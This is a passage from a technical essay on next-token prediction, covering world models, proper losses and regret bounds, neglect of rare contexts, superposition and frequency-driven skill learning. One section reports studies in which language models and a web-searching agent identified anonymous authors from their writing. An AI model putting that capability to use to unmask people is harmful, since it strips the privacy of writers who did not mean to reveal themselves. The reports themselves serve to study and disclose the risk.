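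But the murderer's identity is also a common cause of many other words, such as those describing an evasive answer in chapter three and a muddy boot in chapter nine. Suppose that 50 kinds of clue each bear on 200 kinds of later remark. A predictor that linked every clue directly to every remark would need 10,000 links. One that used the clues to estimate who the murderer is, and then used that estimate to predict the remarks, would need only 250.

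*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models each document as the product of a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", which makes "beer" and "wine" more likely throughout. A predictor that used only the last few words would lose the information about the bar and might predict a three-course menu instead. But this model of text assumes a hidden context, so it can't show that a trained network will find one.

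Premise 3 is therefore an empirical claim. The saving is large only if the corpus contains many of the 10,000 combinations. If it contains only 20, memorising 20 links takes less capacity than representing the murderer. The solution that uses the least capacity in a network may also differ from the shortest program, and networks often learn shortcuts that work on their training data.

An experimenter could test the premise by finding a network's estimate of a cause and changing it. If the network uses a shared representation, all the predictions that depend on the cause should change together, including predictions for combinations that never occurred in training. If it uses separate links, most of those predictions should stay the same. A small version of this test on the review network supported a shared representation, because setting the value of a single neuron changed the tone of everything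 the network wrote.

Scott Alexander offers the human brain as a precedent in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain builds its model of the world by learning to predict what it will sense next. If the theory is right, prediction can lead to a world model in at least one kind of learner. But evolution also prepared the brain, and the brain's predictions are about the world it lives in, so the precedent doesn't establish that a network trained on text will learn a world model too.

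### Predictions that are too hard to learn

Yudkowsky's examples support the claim that the objective keeps rewarding better prediction, but they also show that premise 4 can fail. In a list of hashes, each followed by the random 128-bit password it came from, almost certainly only one password fits each hash. A predictor with unlimited computing power would therefore have practically zero loss on the passwords. If the hash function is secure, no real model can do much better than guess, so it loses about 128 bits per password. All of this is excess loss, but no feasible amount of training will remove it.

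Yudkowsky concedes that GPT won't factorise large numbers. He also mentions a milder version of the same problem, which is that people may spend hours or days on a text, while a model has a fixed number of processing steps to predict each token. For many regularities, working out the cause may take too much computation, even when the text determines what the cause is.

If researchers generate the training text themselves, they can calculate the lowest possible loss and measure how close training gets to it. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for human writing. An indirect test is to check whether models have learned regularities that help with prediction but that writers didn't intend to reveal.

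### Guessing who wrote a text

A document's vocabulary, punctuation, opinions and mistakes all come from its author, so a model that identifies the author can predict the rest of the text a little better.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely author of a 125-word passage from her unpublished draft about a television series. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude had no memory of earlier conversations, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had never published film reviews, so the model can't simply have matched the topic to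 her usual subjects.

Claude's explanations for these guesses were often nonsense. It could use the traces of Piper's style without being able to describe them. When Piper tried passages by friends who publish little, Claude failed to name them but guessed other members of the same circle, apparently because it recognised the group's habits. In one test, it named two people who belonged to the same Discord channel as the real author.

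Piper is easy to identify because so much of her writing is on the web. But a blogger who describes himself as a very minor internet personality got similar results with Opus 4.7 in *Claude knows who you are*. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested the ability more systematically and found that leading models could name many authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Having an AI paraphrase the text only partly prevented identification, because the content still contained clues.

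Pretraining may not be responsible for this ability. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the same blogger reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never guessed correctly. Some commenters thought the model still had the ability from pretraining but that later training had taught it not to use it. Others suggested that Anthropic might once have trained the skill directly, or that Opus 4.8 was worse at several things. A good test, proposed by one commenter, would be to give a blog post followed by "Posted by" to a model that has had only pretraining, and compare its answers with those of the finished version.

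The largest numbers come from experiments that combine a model with other tools. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. It also identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews.

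In another experiment, they matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles from a fixed set. When they required 99% of the matches to be correct, the method found 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the best candidates, since searching alone found only 4.4%.

Lermen and colleagues note that the models used the same signals a skilled investigator would, but much more cheaply. The forum users were easier to identify than most because they hadn't been trying to hide. These experiments show that models can connect small disclosures, but are weaker evidence about pretraining than Piper's tests, in which the model had to rely on what it had already learned. Users are bad at noticing such disclosures. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that remove names and cities from messages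 often leave in landmarks that let a model infer the city.

Accuracy at guessing people's characteristics can overstate a model's ability when most of those people belong to one group. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) asked models to guess people's characteristics from their posts. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, but 79% of the people were White, so always guessing "White" would have been just as accurate. It correctly identified 96% of the White people and did little better than chance on every other group.

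Age raises a similar problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that formal writing is often correlated with older authors in ordinary data, so a correct guess of an author's age may reflect only a stereotype. Its tests therefore use texts that go against the stereotype.

Writing contains some information about the groups its author belongs to. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) tested a program that assigns texts to authors, using texts whose real authors weren't among the options. The program tended to choose someone who shared a demographic characteristic with the real author, such as generation.

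Together, the experiments are good evidence that predictors learn things about authors that the authors didn't mean to convey. They also suggest that the learning is uneven. Models do best with people who have written a lot online, as one would expect if the corpus determined which causes are worth representing.

### Sutskever's view in 2025

By Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, in November 2025, Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He still thought of the pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He saw a great advantage in developers not having to think hard about which data to use, since they use everything. With reinforcement learning they have to choose the tasks, and he suspected that they often choose ones that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

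But he had become more doubtful about how much models learn from this data. He said they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make. He added that when a model makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the data happened to give the right answer less support. He expected 100 times more scale to make a difference but not to transform everything.

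He was talking about the models of late 2025, and he gave no measurements. He still accepted that text reflects the world, but he doubted that training gets close enough to recover that world. The words "by people" also matter, because text leaves out whatever people didn't think worth writing down.

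## What log loss guarantees for other uses, and where the guarantee ends

A predictor with the true next-token probabilities would serve every user of its forecasts, whatever their goals. Real models only approximate those probabilities, so the case for goal-neutrality also requires that a nearly correct forecast be nearly as useful as the true one for every purpose. Statisticians and information theorists have proved several theorems to this effect. These theorems are the strongest formal support for calling next-token prediction neutral, but they all rely on averages over contexts.

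### Proper losses and regret

A loss function scores forecasts. Let *p* be the true probability of rain, *q* the forecast, and L(*p*, *q*) the average loss from forecasting *q*. The loss is proper if no forecast has a lower average loss than *q* = *p*.

Log loss is proper, and so is squared error, also called the Brier score. If a forecaster gives rain a probability *q*, the squared error is (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it doesn't. Absolute error, which is 1 − *q* if it rains and *q* if it doesn't, isn't proper. If the chance of rain is 70%, its average is 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, so the forecaster does best by saying that rain is certain.

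The regret of a forecast is the extra loss that comes from using *q* instead of *p*:

regret = L(*p*, *q*) − L(*p*, *p*)

For log loss the regret is the KL divergence, and for squared error it is (*p* − *q*)². Suppose the true probability *p* is 0.7 and the forecast *q* is 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.0216 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The squared-error regret is 0.01.

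### How log loss limits regret under other losses

In that example the KL divergence is larger than the squared-error regret. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that something similar holds for every forecast of a yes-or-no event and for every proper loss that is smooth and convex in *q*:

KL divergence ≥ regret / C

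The constant C depends on the loss but not on *p* or *q*. For squared error, the inequality becomes KL ≥ (*p* − *q*)². A forecaster who doesn't know how users will score the forecasts can therefore limit the regret under all these other losses by minimising log loss.

Painsky and Wornell sketch the proof in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018). As the forecast *q* moves away from *p*, the regret grows at a rate of |*q* − *p*| × w(*q*), where w is a weight that depends on the loss. For squared error the weight is always 2. For log loss it is 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 at *q* = 0.5 and about 101 at *q* = 0.01. Convexity limits how steeply the weight can rise near 0 and 1, so a convex proper loss with weight w never has more than w(½)/2 times the weight of log loss at any *q*. Adding up the growth from *p* to *q* gives the theorem, with C just above w(½)/2.

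The convexity condition excludes some losses that people use, such as the boosting loss, which some methods for combining weak classifiers minimise. Its weight rises faster than that of log loss. If an event is impossible and the forecast is 0.0001, the boosting regret is about 0.02, which is 200 times the KL divergence. The ratio grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because a forecast can have a tiny squared error and an infinite log loss. Painsky and Wornell found this in 33,134 rain forecasts that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology made over three days in April 2016. In several cases the Bureau put the chance of rain at zero and it then rained, so the average log loss was infinite. They adjusted the forecasts with a simple curve fitted to January's data by minimising log loss.

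| Score | Bureau's forecasts | Adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Infinite | 0.234 |
| Squared error | 0.0676 | 0.0675 |
| Wrong calls at a 35% threshold | 8.98% | 9.01% |

The adjustment made the log loss finite and barely changed the other two scores. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (2015) also recommends log loss over squared error, as the "most selective" of the usual choices.

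Log loss still suits some users slightly better than others. Raising a forecast from a correct 1% to 2% adds about 0.0031 nats to the expected loss, while raising it from a correct 50% to 51% adds only 0.0002. Squared error penalizes the two mistakes equally. An insurer, for whom a doubled risk is a serious error, would probably prefer log loss, but someone who bets at roughly even odds has no reason to care more about the mistake at 1%.

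The theorem also covers only two outcomes, whereas a model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Painsky and Wornell extend it to any finite number of outcomes, but for narrower families of losses. Their theorem does not cover losses that jump at a threshold, such as the number of wrong predictions. Many practical decisions have losses like this because they are choices between two actions, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it at home.

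### Any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1

Marcus Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives a different argument, which covers threshold decisions and any number of outcomes. Someone chooses an action *a*, which has a payoff u(*a*, *x*) between 0 and 1 if the outcome is *x*. Let A be the best action under the true probabilities *p*, and B the best action under the forecast *q*. The regret from trusting the forecast is the sum over outcomes of *p*(*x*) × [u(A, *x*) − u(B, *x*)].

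1. Under *q*, action B looks at least as good as A, so the sum of *q*(*x*) × [u(A, *x*) − u(B, *x*)] is zero or negative.
2. Subtracting that sum from the regret can't make it smaller, so the regret is at most the sum of [*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] × [u(A, *x*) − u(B, *x*)].
3. Two payoffs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the regret is at most the sum of |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|.
4. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence.

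regret ≤ √(2 × KL divergence)

Suppose a stallholder can sell ice cream, which earns 2/3 on a dry day and nothing in the rain, or umbrellas, which earn 1 in the rain and nothing on a dry day. The true chance of a dry day is 0.7, but the forecast is 0.6. At 0.6 the two goods look equally profitable, so the stallholder might choose umbrellas, which earn 0.3 on average, instead of ice cream, which earns 0.467. The loss of 0.167 is the largest this forecast could cause for any payoffs between 0 and 1, and it is below the formula's limit of 0.208.

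The square root makes this guarantee weaker than Painsky and Wornell's, since halving the limit requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter. Hutter also proves a limit that is much lower when a fully informed person would almost always succeed. If that person would never lose anything, the regret is at most twice the KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is then 0.02 instead of 0.14.

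The argument assumes that the action doesn't change the outcome, and that the payoff depends on what the model predicts. A farmer's harvest depends on rain, but a language model predicts the word "rain". The guarantee applies to the farmer only if the text is a good record of the weather.

### Universal prediction

Information theorists knew of this link long before language models. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, review methods for predicting a sequence without knowing what kind of source produces it. They call a predictor universal if it eventually does about as well as one that knew the source from the start. Averaged over a whole sequence, the bound above implies that a predictor with vanishing excess log loss also has vanishing regret for every bounded loss. Under some conditions, if no predictor can learn a class of sources quickly under log loss, none can do so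 under other losses either.

The guarantee is strong for Solomonoff's ideal predictor. If the source takes a million bits to describe and the sequence is a trillion tokens long, the predictor's average excess log loss is so small that decisions based on its forecasts have an average regret of at most about 0.0012, for any payoffs between 0 and 1. *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Lomnitz and Feder, 2013) drops the assumption that a random source produces the sequence, and shows that forecasts based on slightly randomised past frequencies work for a large class of losses.

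In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) applied similar reasoning to language models. They observed that people can restate many classification tasks as sentence completion. For example, a user can judge whether a film review is favourable by adding "This movie is" and comparing the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it, and they prove that a model whose excess loss is ε can solve such tasks with an error that shrinks in proportion to √ε. This is evidence for neutrality, because nobody has to choose the task before training.

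### One predictor for many losses

These theorems are most useful when the KL divergence is close to zero. In the past few years, computer scientists have studied what a forecaster can guarantee when the divergence is larger.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) starts with a medical example. A doctor might use the estimated probability that someone has an infectious disease to decide whether that person can go for a walk, or whether they can work in a nursing home. A mistake would do far more harm in the nursing home. If the doctor knew the true probability, they could make both decisions well by comparing it with a different threshold for each.

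A single best guess does not serve every use. If 60% of days are dry and the other 40% have 10 millimetres of rain, the guess with the lowest average squared error is 4 millimetres, and the one with the lowest average absolute error is zero. Neither can be worked out from the other, but both can be worked out from the full probabilities. This is a good reason to train a model to predict a whole distribution, as next-token training does.

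However, Gopalan and colleagues point out that fitting a model by minimising log loss, as logistic regression does, gives no particularly strong guarantee when none of the available models matches the truth. The square-root bound still holds, but the KL divergence may never get small enough to make it useful.

They therefore propose a different target, an omnipredictor. For every loss in some family, a user can apply a simple transformation to an omnipredictor's forecasts and do about as well as the best of a set of rival models, even if those were built for that loss. Their method for finding one relies on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many groups. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), later researchers achieved the same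 goal for more general losses under weaker conditions.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the fact that moving an omnipredictor towards the true probabilities can only reduce its loss. Training on average log loss doesn't guarantee movement towards the true probabilities. For example, switching from the two-town predictor to the coast-only one lowers the average loss on a corpus with few desert entries, but it moves the desert forecasts much further from the truth.

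A predictor with lower log loss can also be worse for some users when the contexts stay the same. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes an event that happens half the time and a forecaster who always announces either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's squared error is 0.2, lower than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%.

A user can bet on the event, winning 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or take the other side of the bet. Betting on the event is better whenever its chance is above 10%. A user who is always told 50% always bets on the event and earns 0.4 per round, but a user who follows the apparently better forecaster earns only 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper loss has examples like this.

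Log loss gives that forecaster an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong. But the problem returns if the forecaster announces 5% and 95% instead. Its average log loss is then about 0.64 nats, against 0.69 for always saying 50%, yet the user makes the same bets as before and still earns only 0.3. This is consistent with the square-root bound, because the event happens 20% of the time when the forecast is 5%, so the forecasts are far from the truth. The bound limits the harm from a forecast that is close to the truth, but it doesn't establish that when two forecasters are both imperfect, the one with lower log loss is better for every user.

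Kleinberg and colleagues propose measuring forecasters by their worst regret under any bounded proper loss, which they call the U-calibration error. Their algorithm keeps the total error over T rounds to the order of √T, which is as good as if the forecaster had known the user's payoffs. But they calculate regret relative to a forecaster who always announces the overall average, which is a weak standard. It rained in about 9% of the Australian observations, so a forecaster who said 9% every time would have matched this standard without helping anyone choose a dry day.

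### How rare contexts escape the guarantee

The more serious limit comes from averaging over contexts. Suppose a class of contexts, such as the desert weather entries, makes up a share *f* of the corpus, and the model's average excess loss is *e*. The excess loss splits into two parts:

*e* = *f* × (average KL in the class) + (1 − *f*) × (average KL elsewhere)

Neither part can be negative, so the average KL divergence in the class is at most *e*/*f*. It reaches this value if the model is perfect everywhere else. Putting *e*/*f* into the bound for decisions gives

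average regret in the class ≤ √(2*e*/*f*)

The table uses an excess loss of 0.01 nats, which sounds small.

| Share of contexts | Largest possible KL divergence | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 nats | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.1 nats | 0.45 |
| One in a million | 10,000 nats | None |

Payoffs range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 or more on regret guarantees nothing. With an average excess loss of 0.01 nats, the limit is 1 or more for every class that makes up 2% of the corpus or less. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.2 for a class that makes up a millionth of the corpus, the average excess loss would have to be at most 0.00000002 nats. Nobody could check that without knowing the entropy of human writing.

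The coast-only predictor is a worst case, since all its excess loss comes from the desert. A traveller who packs for whichever weather the predictor gives the higher probability would be right on 10% of desert days instead of 90%.

A defender of neutrality can fairly reply that *e*/*f* is only a ceiling. Much of what a model learns from common text, such as grammar and arithmetic, also helps with rare text, and real models may spread their errors more evenly than the coast-only predictor does. But the loss function doesn't guarantee these benefits, which depend on how models use their limited capacity and on what rare and common texts have in common.

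With enough data, an ideal learner would become neutral, but its guarantee would take much longer to reach rare classes than common ones. The total excess loss of Solomonoff's predictor is limited, so its average in any recurring class falls towards zero. With a million-bit source, a class would have to occur about 35 million times, which is only 0.0035% of a trillion tokens, before the formula guaranteed a regret of 0.2 or less. Real models also have limited capacity, so their excess loss may stop falling long before it reaches zero.

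### Using a model on a different mix of contexts

The same limit applies to anyone whose questions are distributed differently from the corpus. Let *r* be the largest ratio of a context type's frequency in use to its frequency in the corpus. The average KL divergence in use is then at most *r* × *e*, and the average regret is at most √(2*re*).

If the user's contexts have the same distribution as the corpus, *r* is 1, and an excess loss of 0.01 nats limits the regret to 0.14. But if half of a traveller's questions are about the desert and only 1% of the corpus is, *r* is 50 and the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. If a type of context never occurs in the corpus, *r* is infinite. Saunshi and colleagues likewise point out that the lowest possible loss determines a model's next-word probabilities only for contexts that can occur in the corpus.

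A developer could try to remove this dependence by changing the weights. Merhav and Feder describe a predictor that minimises the largest excess loss over a class of possible sources. It is a weighted average of the sources, and nearly all of them, counted by those weights, are about equally far from it. These weights are probably the closest anyone has come to favouring no source, but somebody still has to choose which sources belong in the class. Multicalibration similarly requires somebody to choose the groups.

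Log loss is therefore nearly neutral between decisions based on the same forecast, but not between contexts. Next-token training weights each context by how often it appears in the corpus, and using different weights would mean choosing which contexts matter.

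## The case that frequency and loss act as an implicit goal

Real models learn some regularities and miss others. Critics of goal-neutrality argue that corpus frequencies and log loss together rank the regularities a model could learn. This ranking determines what is worth learning, as a stated goal would, even though nobody wrote it down. By the *e*/*f* bound, a model can have a low average loss and still neglect a rare class of contexts, and the ranking explains why training would push it to do so.

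### Frequency times bits

Learning a regularity lowers the average loss by the share of tokens it applies to multiplied by the bits it saves on each of those tokens. Three invented but plausible cases show how widely this product can vary.

| Regularity | How often it applies | Bits saved each time | Gain per token | Gain over a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rule | 1 token in 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 bits | 50 billion bits |
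| Common fact | 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 0.00008 bits | 80 million bits |
| Rare fact | 1 in a billion | 10 | 0.00000001 bits | 10,000 bits |

Suppose a rare fact saves 20 times as many bits per use as a grammar rule, but the grammar rule saves five million times as many bits over the whole corpus because it applies far more often. A model with room for only one more regularity gets the lowest loss by learning the one with the largest product of frequency and bits saved per use.

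The product of frequency and loss does not measure how much an error matters to a reader. Suppose a medical leaflet gives a dose of 5 milligrams, and a model gives "5" a probability of 25% and "50" a probability of 75%. The loss is 2 bits. The loss is also 2 bits if a novelist writes "large" where the model gave "large" 25% and "big" 75%, although only the error about the dose could kill somebody.

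### Betting on the next token

The claim that log loss is a goal has an exact form. Imagine a gambler who, before each token of the corpus, divides all their money among the possible next tokens. They put a fraction q(*x*) on token *x*, and a bookmaker pays o(*x*) times the stake on the token that occurs. The gambler's money is therefore multiplied by q(*x*) × o(*x*) at each step. Taking base-2 logarithms and adding up over the corpus gives the number of times the money doubles:

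doublings = Σ log₂ o(*x*) − total log loss

The gambler cannot control the odds, so the only way to get richer is to lower the log loss. If two gamblers face the same bookmaker, the difference in how many times their money doubles equals the difference in their total log loss. On average, a gambler who knows the true probabilities does best, and everyone else's money grows more slowly by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and their own. Minimising log loss is therefore the same as maximising the growth of money bet on the next token of this corpus.

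This goal favors the coast-only weather predictor over the two-town predictor when 1% of the corpus's entries come from the desert. If both bet on that corpus, the coast-only predictor's wealth grows by about 0.027 more doublings per entry. After 1,000 entries it will typically be 27 doublings ahead, or more than 100 million times as rich, although it is badly wrong about every desert day.

The probabilities that would win the most in bets on the next token would also compress the corpus best, since, as *Information Capacity* (2025) notes, lowering the cross-entropy shortens the compressed data. Most people use language models for purposes other than betting on text or compressing it.

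The goal leads to neglect only when the gambler can't learn everything, and theorists have several formal models of that situation.

### Compression needs a measure of what matters

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced, deals with compression that loses information. The rate is how much information the compressed version keeps, and the distortion is how much error it introduces. The best compression depends on how error is defined. A JPEG image leaves out subtle variations in colour because most viewers don't notice them, but a botanist comparing petal colours might want a format that kept those variations and blurred the background.

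Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, apply this theory to language models, and they call compression "inherently opinionated". They use a version of it called the information bottleneck. Let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows, and Z the model's internal representation of X. The best representation minimises

I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z)

The first term is the number of bits the representation keeps about the text so far, and I(Y; Z) is the number of bits it provides about the text that follows. The constant β sets how many bits of memory one bit of prediction is worth. If β is close to zero, the best representation keeps nothing, and as β grows, it keeps more of what helps with prediction.

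The distortion here is the extra log loss from predicting with the representation instead of the full text, which equals I(X; Y) − I(Y; Z). A detail of the past that doesn't help predict later text is therefore not worth keeping at any β, however much it matters to someone. A detail that helps a little is worth keeping only if β is large enough.

Conklin and colleagues tracked these quantities during the pretraining of OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Its representations first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the preceding text, approaching the theoretical limit as the loss levelled off. Smaller models compressed less successfully in this way. Across six families of open models, those closer to the limit tended to score higher on six benchmarks.

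This is some evidence that next-token training makes models discard information selectively. But the estimates mostly cover single tokens, and at most a few neighbouring ones, so they can't show whether knowledge of deserts or murderers survived. Earlier experiments on small networks also found that this kind of compression can depend on the type of network and isn't necessary for good generalisation. The benchmark result partly supports the other side, because it suggests that what a model keeps for predicting text is also useful for quite different tests.

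### Which features fit in a small network

The information bottleneck describes the ideal trade-off but not how a network stores what it keeps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied storage in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network compressed a list of numbers into a shorter list and then reconstructed the original. Each number in the original list stood for a feature of the input, such as whether a phrase is about music. The loss weighted each feature's squared error by an importance that the experimenters chose.

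A purely linear network does best by keeping the most important features, one per dimension, and dropping the rest. Adding a nonlinear step that replaces negative outputs with zero makes superposition possible, where the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. An active feature then also slightly activates the features that overlap with it, but this interference rarely does any harm if most features are inactive most of the time.

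With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were inactive. When they were always active, it kept the two most important. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues then drew a phase diagram of how a network can allocate one dimension between two features. The network can store only the first feature, store only the second, or store both in opposite directions. If it stores both, it reconstructs either feature perfectly when only one is active, but makes errors when both are. The best arrangement changes abruptly as the features' importance and sparsity change.

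Suppose the extra feature is a tenth as important as the other, and each is active a fraction *p* of the time with a strength between 0 and 1. Dropping the extra feature gives a loss of 0.1 × (*p*/3 − *p*²/4), and storing both gives a loss of 1.1 × *p*²/6. Storing both is better when *p* is below about 0.16. The network therefore keeps the less important feature if the two are rarely active together, and otherwise drops it completely.

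The importances in this experiment are an explicit goal, since the experimenters set them. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, made all features equally important and varied only how often they occurred. Frequency then had the effect that the hand-set importances had, in that the networks were more likely to represent the more frequent features and, when widened, added features roughly in order of frequency.

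They also found that a narrow network drops some features even when all of them are equally frequent and important. With 10,000 identical features, about 50 active at a time, narrow networks represented one group well and nearly ignored the rest. Dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, whereas representing it adds interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. The width at which representing every feature becomes worthwhile grows roughly as *E* × log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the number of features and *E* the number active at once. When frequencies are unequal, this width is larger. When all features are equal, nothing about them explains why the network dropped one and kept another, so an omission doesn't always show that a feature was less frequent or important.

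*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) connects the two theories by treating superposition as compression past the point where a network can store its features without loss.

Real language models may blur rare features instead of dropping them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) distinguishes weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them with some overlap. In the strong case, loss should fall in inverse proportion to the model's width (an exponent of 1). Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 across four families of open language models, which fits the strong case. In their toy networks, rarer features still had more overlap than common ones, so frequency affected how clearly a network represented a feature.

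However, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the model has to be able to output all of them, so the result doesn't establish that models also represent every rare fact or concept.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the frequency ranking to skills and facts. They assume that what a model has to learn comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a piece or not. They also assume that some pieces reduce the loss more than others, so that the best order of learning follows their usefulness, and that the frequencies with which text calls for them follow a power law. The *k*th most useful piece then applies to a share of tokens proportional to

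*k*^−(α+1)

If every piece saves the same number of bits when it applies, a model that has learned the first *n* pieces has an excess loss proportional to the total frequency of the remaining pieces, which scales as *n*^−α. If each piece also takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls as a power of the model's size. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a piece, the last piece it learns is the one that occurs exactly that many times in the data.

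Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks to test the mechanism, with some subtasks appearing far more often than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on real text with the Pythia models. Among the six smallest, loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. On the assumptions above, a model ten times larger would learn ten times as many pieces, and the last piece it learned would be about 12 times rarer than the smaller model's last. Its excess loss would fall by only about 17%. They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and sorted them into groups that seemed to use the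 same skill. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the match is weak support at best.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn comes in discrete pieces. On most tokens, the loss improved gradually over several model sizes. If the assumption is right, many pieces would have to contribute to each of those predictions. A smooth process might explain the data more simply.

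Later work changes the ranking but keeps the role of frequency. The quantization model assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "Domino model", in which some skills start to develop when others are finished. The Domino model predicts that loss falls as fast with training time as with model size, which seems closer to published results. Under this model, a rare skill would still develop late, but much earlier than its frequency alone would suggest. The paper doesn't present the Domino model as a full description, and the model's predictions are clearly wrong for some frequency distributions.

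Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, divide the demand for a skill, meaning the share of examples that need it, by how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A network may find it hard to learn to compute *x*⁸ directly, but much easier once it can square a number. When they trained a network on 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty, it learned the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. They tested the theory on artificial tasks and on turning digits into English number words, but not on large language models.

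On this account, skills are ranked by frequency times bits saved, divided by how hard they are to learn given the skills the model already has. A model can learn a rare skill early if it is a small step from common ones, and a common skill later if it depends on several others.

### Embers of autoregression

In 2023 the linguist Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for signs that the frequencies in the training text affect how trained language models behave. They argued that a system trained on next-token prediction, also called autoregression, should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They called these effects "embers of autoregression".

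*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) summarises the results for GPT-4. The model decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

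The derivation uses Bayes' rule, under which a decoder that isn't sure of the letters should combine the evidence from the cipher with how common each possible message is. This is the right way to predict text, but it works poorly for someone who needs an unusual message decoded exactly.

OpenAI trained o1, released as a preview in September 2024, with reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it scored 99.9% when making acronyms from the second letter of each word, and 100% when using the first letter.

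The remaining gaps appeared when the tasks got harder. o1 was much better at sorting a list into alphabetical order than into reverse order when every word began with "i". When a coded message was probable, o1 decoded a 12-letter shift as well as a 13-letter shift, which is common on the internet, but it did worse on the 12-letter shift when the message was improbable. It also used far more reasoning tokens on some rare task variants, even when it was just as accurate on them as on the common ones.

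Later tests found similar effects. In *CipherBank* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.7, against 17.8 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company. But models generally still did better on familiar texts, such as lines from Shakespeare, than on private data with no predictable wording. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) kept the wording and structure of lists fixed and found that models' counting accuracy depended on the kind of thing they counted. This shows that content affects tasks where it shouldn't, but doesn't link the effect to frequency in the corpus.

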